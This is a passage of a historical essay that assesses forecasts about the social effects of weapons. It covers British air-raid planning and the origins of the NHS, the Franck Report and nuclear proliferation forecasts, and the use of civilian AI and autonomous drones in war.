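The effect on evacuation is clearer. By the end of September 1939, fear of bombing had led over 1.4 million people, or 17 percent of the population, to leave Greater London. No bombs had yet fallen on it, and Germany had no plan for an immediate attack. Fewer people, about 900,000, left between mid-1940 and mid-1941, when Germany was bombing the city.

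The forecast of panic also made the government reluctant to provide deep shelters. It worried that people who felt safe underground would refuse to come up and go to work. Londoners took over the tube stations anyway in September 1940, and the government gave way, as an earlier government had in September 1917.

### The hospitals and the National Health Service

The forecast had its largest effect on hospitals. Before the war, Britain had two hospital systems, which had grown up without a plan. Independent charities ran the voluntary hospitals, and local authorities ran the rest, many of them in former workhouses. The Ministry of Health knew little about either. In *Preparations*, Titmuss cites later surveys that found England and Wales had been about 98,000 beds short before the first air raid.

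No local authority could have coped with the expected casualties, so in June 1938 the government told the health departments to organise a national service. Officials in the new hospital division privately disbelieved the Air Ministry's figures but did not feel competent to challenge them. A Cabinet committee settled on 300,000 beds for air raid victims because it thought that was the most the country could provide. Over the whole war, hospitals in Britain admitted about 86,000 people injured by enemy action.

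The overestimate meant that other patients waited longer for treatment. When war broke out, hospitals emptied about 140,000 beds for casualties who did not arrive. *Hospitals in Transition* records that in the first eight months the emergency service admitted about 82,000 sick soldiers but only 1,340 civilians, not counting transfers between hospitals. Most of these civilians were evacuated children. Many hospitals kept beds reserved for years. *Hospitals for the Sick* describes an incomplete survey in 1942 that found more than 43,000 civilians waiting for treatment. Some children with squints had been waiting for two years.

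But patients also benefited. By October 1939 the service had installed nearly 1,000 new operating theatres. It improved laboratories, set up a blood transfusion service and opened special centres for burns, fractures and head injuries. Doctors no longer had to consider ownership when sending a patient from a charity's hospital to a council's.

In 1948 the National Health Service took over most of Britain's hospitals and offered everyone free treatment. The emergency service already had some of its features, having grouped more than 2,000 hospitals by region, paid for care out of national taxes and brought specialists to places that had few. The emergency service's surveys had also shown ministers how bad many hospitals were. Titmuss thought that expectations of the war had shaped the hospital services of 1945 at least as much as the war itself.

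In a chapter reprinted in *Welfare and Wellbeing*, he also argues that because bombs could hit the rich as well as the poor, the government came to offer help to everyone, with little of the stigma that the poor had faced before the war.

Titmuss wanted a welfare state, so he may have been too ready to see one taking shape. The historian Vaudagna calls him its "leading and enthusiastic student". Some of Titmuss's own evidence counts against a simple link. The emergency service was temporary and left every hospital with its existing owner. The ministry had wide legal powers but usually had to negotiate, because hospitals guarded their independence and competed for the patients the government paid for. Many doctors objected to full-time salaries, and the ministry gave in. If the government had shut the service down in 1945, the old system could have carried on.

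The emergency service probably made the National Health Service easier to design and weakened the case for the old system. Parliament still had to decide who should own the hospitals and whether peacetime patients should pay. The voluntary hospitals had been running out of money before the war, so some reform was likely anyway.

None of the planners seems to have foreseen this. They were trying to estimate how many beds and coffins London would need. Because of the casualties they expected, they built a national hospital service before any bombs had fallen. This social consequence therefore came more from a mistaken forecast about the weapon than from the weapon itself.

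### Did the precautions defeat the forecast?

The forecast may have failed partly because people acted on it, which would make it a self-defeating forecast.

Planners overestimated the tonnage of bombs that Germany would drop mainly because they had overestimated the German air force. British fighters, unlike shelters and hospitals, could also reduce that tonnage, and they helped push the Germans into bombing at night, when each ton caused fewer casualties.

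Precautions probably did much more to reduce casualties per ton. In several South London boroughs in December 1940, only about half the people with a shelter nearby used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if all of them had, medium-sized bombs would have killed or seriously injured half as many people. Evacuation also helped. During the air raids, children were less than half as likely as women under 65 to go to hospital with injuries, mainly because so many had left the cities. The day raids of 1917, which hit people who had little warning, caused 121 casualties per ton, so fifty may not have been absurd for an unprepared city. Barcelona's figure of 17 is not evidence against this, because Barcelona had shelters too.

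Nobody can say what gas would have done to Britain, because Germany never dropped it there. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that gas might make up a quarter of the bombs, and the government issued 38 million gas masks that autumn. Germany may have held back because it thought gas would achieve little against people with masks, or because it feared retaliation, in which case the masks made no difference to its decision.

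Titmuss thought precautions helped prevent panic. He described evacuation and the shelters as safety valves, because people could bear the raids more easily if they knew they were free to leave. This is plausible, but he admitted his explanations were speculative. The measures aimed directly at panic hardly mattered, and the emergency stations for psychiatric casualties closed for lack of patients. Durodie, Jones and colleagues, in *Public Panic and Morale*, give some credit to people's part in their own defence, but point out that German bombers could not deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area.

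Germany provides a rough test of whether Londoners stayed calm only because the raids were lighter than the planners had expected. The British air minister told Parliament in April 1944 that Bomber Command had dropped over 48,000 tons on Germany in three months (Hansard 1944). This was about 530 tons a day, not far below what the Air Staff had expected Britain to face. The bombs fell on many cities instead of one, and the Germans had shelters and lived in a police state. Still, German cities did not collapse in panic, and the government fought on for another year.

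## The atomic bomb and the scientists who forecast its effects

Britain's Air Staff had extrapolated, badly, from the bombing of an earlier war, but the physicists who built the atomic bomb had no such record to work from. Some of them still predicted how it would affect world politics. A committee of scientists in Chicago finished one forecast five weeks before the first test, which took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The forecast included enough dates and sizes that it could be checked against later events.

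The atomic bomb is the best evidence so far that a weapon's social consequences can be foreseen. The scientists who made the forecasts had worked on the bomb themselves. They predicted its political effects as well as the size of the explosion, but they got some of the most important things wrong.

### Frisch, Peierls and the one-pound bomb

In early 1940 most physicists who had considered a uranium bomb expected it to need tons of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugees at the University of Birmingham, explained in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* why it might need far less. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is a lighter form, uranium-235. They estimated that if a factory could separate this form, little more than a pound would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. The bomb would hold the uranium in two pieces, each too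 small to explode, and push them together over the target.

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235. In fact, a plain ball of uranium-235 has to weigh about 50 kilograms before it can explode, over a hundred times as much, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64. The memorandum also said the factory for separating uranium-235 might be small enough to escape notice, but the American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed tens of thousands of people.

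Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but their comments on it have held up better than their technical forecast. They expected the wind to spread radioactive material, so that the bomb would kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They thought no shelter would protect people on a large scale. They argued that if Germany got the bomb, the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start work at once even if it never meant to attack anyone. This is the reasoning behind nuclear deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening to retaliate.

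### Bohr's warning

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and later visited the American bomb project. He thought Britain and the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, because an agreement to control it would be harder to reach afterwards. In May 1944 he wrote to Churchill to warn him about competition between nations (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). In a memorandum that July, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum, he wrote that without such an agreement any temporary advantage might "be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

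In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb project. Their written agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. "Tube alloys" was the project's British code name. Three days later, according to *Bush's Memo of Conference* by the American science administrator Vannevar Bush (1944), Roosevelt told a small group that the Supreme Court judge Felix Frankfurter was very worried about how governments would handle the project after the war. Frankfurter had been talking to Bohr. Lord Cherwell, who had advised Churchill on bombing German cities, was at the meeting.

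Bohr's forecast is hard to assess because he gave no date and did not say what form the menace would take. Part of it was uncontroversial even inside the US government. In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly on the bomb eventually.

### What the Franck committee argued

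The Chicago committee had seven members, all from the Metallurgical Laboratory, which worked on producing plutonium for the bomb. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired it, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was a member. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which the committee finished on 11 June 1945.

The committee considered three ways in which the United States might protect itself without an international agreement, and rejected them all.

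Secrecy about the bomb would be hard to keep. The basic physics was common knowledge, British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, and Soviet physicists had understood the main facts in 1940. Once the war ended, the project's scientists would scatter to universities and go on working on related problems.

Another way to keep a monopoly was to buy up the world's uranium. The West controlled the largest known deposits, but there were old mines in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land. A country that size very likely had large deposits of its own. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, disagreed. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Groves considered control of the ores even more important than secrecy for keeping a monopoly and put a lot of effort into securing them.

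The last option was to stay ahead by building more and better bombs. The committee replied that a larger stockpile "will not make us safe from sudden attack". An enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities.

That left an international agreement or, failing that, moving people and factories out of the big cities. The committee estimated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy at least 500 square miles, and that it would be easy to pick out a hundred American districts of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the country. The government would therefore have to spread out people and industry until no 500 square miles were worth attacking.

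The committee thought the chance of an agreement to ban the bomb depended on how the world first learned of it. If the United States used it on Japan without warning, other countries would hardly trust American proposals for a ban. The committee favored demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was hopeless, it saw even more reason not to use the bomb yet, because every month the bomb stayed secret would delay the arms race.

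### Two versions of the text

Anyone judging the report's forecasts needs the original text, because the version most people first read was different. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report. The officer who passed on the request believed the aim was to show that scientists had recognised political problems "some time before the bombs were dropped". The scientists may therefore have wanted the report published partly to prove their foresight.

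Wellerstein found that Army censors cut political passages with no technical content. They also changed a description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than a rocket to a thousand times, probably because "million" hinted at the hydrogen bomb. They inked out another sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until 2014, when another copy turned up in the National Archives. As far as he could make out, it expressed the fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

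One edit to the committee's report affects how its forecast is scored. In the original, the committee expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", with 6 percent of its 20 kilograms of active material splitting. In the edited version, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), a bomb of that power may already be possible "at present". Nobody seems to know who made the change. The July test released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so the original forecast was ten years too cautious, but readers of the edited version could not have known that.

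### Scoring the report

Most of the committee's predictions applied only if nations failed to agree on control. Nations did fail to agree, so it is fair to judge those predictions by what happened.

| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb stays an American secret for no more than a few years | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 | Right |
| An arms race is on by the morning after the first demonstration | Stalin ordered an all-out effort two weeks after Hiroshima; a smaller Soviet project had begun during the war | Right |
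| Other nations make up the American lead in three or four years | The Soviet Union took four; Britain took seven and France nearly fifteen | Right about the one that mattered most |
| They draw even in eight to ten years | The Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs by 1955, but far fewer weapons than the United States | Half right |
| Within ten years, a bomb weighing under a ton can destroy more than ten square miles | Bombs of 1954 could destroy far more, but weighed several tons | Right about power, a few years early about weight |
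| The temptation to strike first may be overwhelming | Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 | Wrong so far |
| Spreading out cities and industry is the only apparent protection | Governments relied mainly on the threat of retaliation | Wrong |
| The race is likely to lead to war | The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly | Wrong so far, though "likely" is not "certain" |

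The committee was most accurate about Soviet progress, which it clearly predicted better than the professionals did. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, a history of nuclear forecasts, reports that American intelligence in 1948 considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated that date in a report issued five days before the Soviet test. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need much longer, perhaps twenty years.

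The committee was partly lucky, however. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, gave its design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without the spying, the committee's forecast of three or four years would have been slightly too short, though still better than the intelligence estimate. The committee also expected French physicists to catch up rapidly, at least on the basic science. France did not test a bomb until 1960, because its governments took years to decide they wanted one.

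The committee greatly underestimated how powerful bombs would become. It expected a 20,000-ton bomb to destroy three square miles, but in 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons of TNT, 750 times as powerful. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the explosion's energy, so the new bomb could destroy about 83 times as much, or some 250 square miles. Two could cover the 500 square miles that the committee had imagined divided into a hundred separate targets. This made spreading out the cities look hopeless. In the early 1950s the federal government had encouraged companies to build new factories away from big cities, but Americans moved to the suburbs mostly for houses and cars.

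The committee was worst at predicting public opinion. It doubted that Americans would approve of using the bomb first, and said it was certain that once they understood the weapon, they would support every attempt to make its use impossible. In a Gallup poll that August, 85 percent approved of the attacks on Japan. The committee had based its view on polls about poison gas, which found that most Americans did not want to use it even to shorten the war. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, although historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war each contributed.

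### Did the committee predict deterrence?

The committee rejected deterrence, although someone who knows how the Cold War turned out can easily read it into the report. The committee mentions the idea of building so many weapons that no nation would attack "from fear of overwhelming retaliation". But it thought retaliation would be poor compensation for tens of millions of dead, and difficult to carry out, because American bombers would have to reach an enemy whose people and factories might be spread over a vast territory.

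The committee came closest to deterrence in its argument about cities. It reasoned that if no single attack could cripple the country, an attack "will not pay" and probably would not happen. This approach relies on denying the enemy a worthwhile target, whereas the Cold War powers relied mainly on threatening revenge. Frisch and Peierls have a better claim to have foreseen the reliance on revenge, although they never said that the counter-threat would keep the peace.

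The committee was wrong partly because it assumed that retaliation would depend on aircraft, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. From 1960 the United States put nuclear missiles on submarines, and no attacker could be confident of finding them all, so striking first made much less sense. The committee could hardly have foreseen such submarines in 1945.

The committee feared that a weaker rival would strike because it was outnumbered. The temptation to strike was also real for a while, but on the stronger side. In the years after 1945, some Americans, including the Secretary of the Navy in 1950, argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal. President Truman rejected the idea.

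The great powers had reasons other than deterrence to avoid a third world war, including their memories of the second, so the absence of one does not prove that deterrence works. Countries that own the bomb have also fought each other. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both sides then took steps to keep the conflict from growing.

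### How many countries would have the bomb?

The Franck committee said little about how many countries would eventually build bombs. Later forecasters discussed at length nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and usually overestimated it.

President Kennedy made the best-known forecast at a press conference on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then described a possible 1970s world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

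Yusuf describes Kennedy's forecast as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy was counting all nuclear states, including the United States. Kennedy also had a treaty to promote, and his warning applied only if the negotiations failed, since he said "unless we are successful".

Even so, he was far off. By 1970 there were six nuclear powers, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. India's test in 1974 made seven at most. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, now counts nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

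Other forecasts in Yusuf's survey went wrong in similar ways. Several included lists of countries that anyone can check, although Yusuf does not score the forecasts as probabilities the way the psychologist Philip Tetlock later scored proliferation forecasts.

- In February 1963 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that at least eight countries might get the bomb within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel did so in time, and India and South Africa did later.
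- In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton named 24 countries that might join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1995. Only Pakistan and South Africa did.
- In 1975 the CIA listed ten countries with both the potential and the incentives to build nuclear explosives. Again, only Pakistan and South Africa did.

Yusuf observes that forecasters had listed every country that eventually built the bomb. This is less impressive because their lists included most of the industrial world and many other countries. Forecasters also got the timing wrong. American analysts expected India to test earlier than it did, and then almost nobody expected its 1998 tests.

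Forecasts of the size of arsenals were no better. A 1957 American estimate was that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

### Bad forecasting

There are three plausible reasons why so few countries got the bomb: the forecasts were poor, the warnings worked, or the world was lucky.

There is good evidence that the forecasts were poor. Forecasters mostly asked which countries were able to build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. Beaton and his co-author John Maddox reckoned that Canada could have built a bomb from 1957, which would make Healey's claim false when he wrote it.

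Benoît Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the word "proliferation" is misleading. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed it from biology in 1961. Cells multiply without anyone deciding they should, but a government has to choose to build a bomb, and most have never tried. By the most pessimistic count, 39 states, about a fifth of the world's countries, have engaged in nuclear activity. Of those that wanted a weapon, 28 gave up and ten succeeded.

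Pelopidas also thinks that experts remember the countries that unexpectedly got the bomb but forget those that unexpectedly gave up their weapons or programmes. If countries build bombs in response to a rival's, Egypt should have built one. It had started a weapons programme in the 1950s, and by the early 1970s it had lost a war to Israel and knew more about Israel's bomb, yet it abandoned the programme. The number of nuclear states has even fallen, because South Africa dismantled its six bombs and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

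Governments that badly wanted a bomb often failed to make one. Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen serious weapons projects. The first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about seventeen years, although by then much of the science was public. He attributes the decline mainly to management. Scientists in the early projects controlled their own work, but rulers such as Saddam Hussein interfered in later ones. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium.

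In 1963, it was reasonable to expect nuclear weapons projects to get quicker as knowledge spread and costs fell, and it would have been hard to predict that they wouldn't. The forecasters were right about the technical trend but didn't account for the governments that had to run the projects.

### Warnings that changed the outcome

Kennedy's forecast may also have been partly self-defeating, because he had the power to act on it and did. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to build one, and the existing nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Germany, Sweden, Japan and Australia, all on McNamara's list, joined the treaty and have not built a bomb.

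The dates limit how much the treaties can explain. Kennedy spoke of ten nuclear powers by 1970, but there were only six when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March of that year. The test ban is a weak explanation too, since France and China refused to sign it and India, which did sign, tested its device underground. Other measures may have mattered more in the 1960s, especially American promises to defend allies. A US intelligence estimate of 1960 had predicted that European countries would not build bombs as long as they trusted those promises. But Britain and France built theirs despite American protection, and many countries without such a promise never tried.

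Hymans doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves most of the credit for the slowdown, because inspections were weak until the early 1990s and projects were already failing by then. This is a good objection for governments that broke the rules, but the treaty may have had more influence on undecided governments. A country has less reason to want a bomb if its neighbours have all promised not to build one.

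The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is now in some trouble. In May 2026 its members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating in November whether to leave the treaty. If Iran left and built a bomb, there would be ten nuclear powers, the number Kennedy feared by 1970.

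### Luck

Luck is a weak explanation for the small number of nuclear states, because dozens of governments decided separately over several decades and most chose not to build a bomb. Luck did affect some cases. Hymans thinks China succeeded in 1964 only because an unusually good manager protected its scientists from Mao, and that with a merely competent manager it would probably still have had no bomb in 1974.

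Luck is a much better explanation for the absence of nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 1 percent in every year since 1945, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would still be about 8 percent. The real risk has varied a great deal, but eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible with a risk most people would find alarming.

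There were also some close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. So the Franck committee's fear of war was not foolish. The committee may have described a real danger that happened not to materialise, though we can't tell from a single history how large the danger was.

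### What the scientists did with their foresight

The warning with the greatest effect was about a German bomb. According to an editor's note to a later article by Szilard, he took the initiative in 1939 in alerting Roosevelt to the experiments that made a bomb seem possible. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously, and British findings then helped persuade the Americans. Germany never came close to building a bomb, so the threat that prompted the enormous Allied project, like the air raids for which Britain prepared hospitals, turned out to be much smaller than feared.

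Szilard also tried to keep the science secret. In early 1939 he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing work on chain reactions, but the leading French group refused. By 1940 American and British journals were holding such papers back. This may have slowed the Germans, who did not learn of American measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. But the secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, much as Frisch and Peierls had worried that a rumour might alert a German one. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on uranium, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

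By the spring of 1945, Szilard was trying to prevent the use of the weapon whose development he had helped start. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes was unimpressed. After the Franck Report, Szilard drafted a petition asking Truman to consider his moral responsibilities before using the bomb. In an early version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he explained that the signers had until recently feared an atomic attack on the United States. Seventy scientists signed the final version, but it did not reach Truman before Hiroshima.

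The Franck Report did not change the decision either. Franck took it to Washington, but Stimson probably never read it. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised in June that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Oppenheimer and other scientists did persuade the committee advising Truman that he should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, according to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US energy department. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, though Stalin already knew much more from his spies.

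Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos because he thought that only a rival bomb could stop Hitler from using one. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he no longer accepted the argument that a rival would build it anyway, and he left the project and returned to Britain. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his example could not influence them. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

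The scientists had more success after the war. Rabinowitch's Chicago group published the Franck Report as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, which Congress established by law in 1946. Their larger aim of international control failed the same year, when the Soviet Union rejected an American plan developed from the scientists' proposals.

The Franck committee had suggested two ways to enforce such control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so tightly that nobody could make bombs, but this would also have ruled out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce what they liked while inspectors kept "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". International inspectors began using a version of the second method in the 1970s under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five countries that had already tested the bomb keep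 it.

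## Artificial intelligence as a dual-use technology

Inspectors can track uranium because it is heavy, scarce and hard to process, but they could not track artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, because it is mostly software that anyone with a copy can duplicate. AI is dual-use in both senses of the term. A program that recognises faces in holiday photographs can also pick out soldiers, and one that finds flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief.

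Forecasts about AI are harder to judge than those in the earlier cases because AI's effects are still unfolding. Some technical forecasts and forecasts about war can already be checked, but most forecasts about who will gain or lose power because of AI either give no date or are not due yet.

### What civilian developers could foresee

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, including in war, even if they did not intend or foresee it. Similarly, someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But if a machine kills a stranger whenever somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, a person who sets it off without ever having heard of it is not to blame, because they could not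 reasonably have foreseen the death.

Trusilo and Danks liken military use of civilian AI to the rock. They expect people to use civilian AI in combat and in support work such as sorting intelligence and organising supplies. They expect this to blur the legal line between civilian and military, so that a company's systems, and perhaps its staff, become targets. They also expect states and armed groups to use civilian AI for hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation campaigns.

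Trusilo and Danks had good evidence, because much of this had already happened. Ukraine had used commercial face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. The defence contractor Palantir had demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on an adapted version of a free language model from the group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for military use.

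Trusilo and Danks's forecast is reliable but not very informative, because a single officer who plans a fuel delivery with a commercial chatbot is enough to make part of it true. EleutherAI's members could have foreseen that some army would use their model, but not that Palantir would use it to build an assistant, or whether that assistant would help anyone win a war. Trusilo and Danks do not try to predict specific products or their effect on wars, or which governments and groups would become more powerful. Their claim that companies could become targets comes closest to predicting a social consequence, but they give no date for it.

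Trusilo and Danks also argue that AI differs in kind from the civilian inventions that armies adopted earlier. Aircraft technology can make a missile fly, but it can't help design the next missile or coordinate an attack, as AI can. The contrast holds for engines and lasers. It is less convincing for electricity and computers, which also improved almost every other technology. If AI resembles those, the past may be a better guide to its effects than they suggest.

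Their easiest forecast to check is a guess that within two or three years, by 2026 or 2027, almost anyone would have access to open models as good as those used in military systems at the time. It has come true, since the open models of 2026 are far better than the one in Palantir's demonstration. But that model was already open, so the forecast was partly true when they made it.

### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

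Researchers made a bolder forecast in an open letter about autonomous weapons, released at an AI conference on 28 July 2015. The Future of Life Institute (2015), the non-profit that hosts the letter, counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) reprints the letter's definition of autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description would count. Cruise missiles would not, nor would drones whose remote pilots make all the targeting decisions.

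The signatories thought autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Because these weapons need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap enough for every major military power to mass-produce, and then to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They called autonomous weapons the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, after the cheap Soviet rifle.

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, but most of the drones there are not autonomous in the letter's sense.

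| How the drone works | Who chooses the target | Autonomous by the 2015 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers it by video until it hits | The pilot | No |
| Software finds the way when jamming blocks satellite navigation | A person | No |
| A pilot picks the target and software flies the last stretch | The pilot | No |
| Software searches for a target, picks one and strikes | The software | Yes |

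Factories have made millions of drones that a pilot steers by video, and many cost only a few hundred dollars. Counting these piloted drones as autonomous weapons would give the signatories too much credit.

A pilot who steers a drone by radio loses it when the enemy jams the signal, which gave both armies a reason to hand more of the work to software. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI was helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), Radio Svoboda quotes an enthusiastic description of software that spots a target from a kilometre away, when the person may not have seen it.

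Some reports of autonomy are about driving or flying, which a machine can do without choosing targets. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), for example, describes a Ukrainian brigade's combat test of AI navigation on a ground robot as the world's first AI-controlled mission of its kind.

Russia seems to have gone further. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The report is good evidence that such weapons exist, but not that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Analysts also think Russia has been flying attack drones by day, when they are less effective, partly to train autonomous systems for later attacks.

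The letter's signatories were right that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. But "years, not decades" is vague and would have fitted five or fifteen years about as well as eleven. Israel had already been selling one narrow kind of autonomous weapon since the 1990s, the Harpy, a drone that searches for radar transmitters and dives into them by itself. The forecast of cheap mass production was right about drones in general, but not yet clearly right about drones that choose their own targets.

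Jamming did not make autonomy inevitable either, because both armies also fly drones that pilots control through a long optical fibre. The fibre unwinds behind the drone, and radio jammers cannot block its signal. A forecaster in 2015 who expected jamming to force armies to let machines choose targets would probably not have thought of this alternative.

The signatories' social forecasts can't be judged yet. The signatories didn't say when terrorists or dictators would acquire autonomous weapons, or when replacing soldiers with machines might make wars easier to start. Armed groups already use small piloted drones, so the first forecast is plausible, but the fighting in Ukraine is little guide to how a dictator would use autonomous drones against his own people.

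The signatories wanted their forecast to prevent what it predicted. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute, and pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the agreements against chemical and biological weapons. Unlike President Kennedy, who could negotiate a treaty after warning about the spread of nuclear weapons, the signatories could only ask governments to act.

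A country fighting for survival also has what Merton called an immediate interest in ignoring such requests. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* raises the question of how a country at war should balance survival against ethics.

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. This is another forecast that can soon be checked, and it would be wise to agree before then on what "lead" means.

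### Company promises about military use

Forecasts about military AI also depend on what its makers are willing to sell. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the US defence department used the company's AI to analyse images from drones. Google responded with AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. A forecaster at the time might reasonably have predicted that Google, at least, would stay out of weapons.

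Google dropped that 2018 pledge in February 2025, so a forecast that relied on it would have been wrong within seven years. In its revised principles, Google instead promises to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the "foreseeable risks", with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law. In a post about the change, two Google executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI. Collingridge expected rivalry to narrow people's choices in this way.

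In January 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the department in early 2026. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

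In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might also be important for defence one day. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons therefore rested partly on a technical judgement, and would weaken as the models improved.

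The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Trump gave the defence department six months to phase Claude out, which suggests the model had become somewhat entrenched. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

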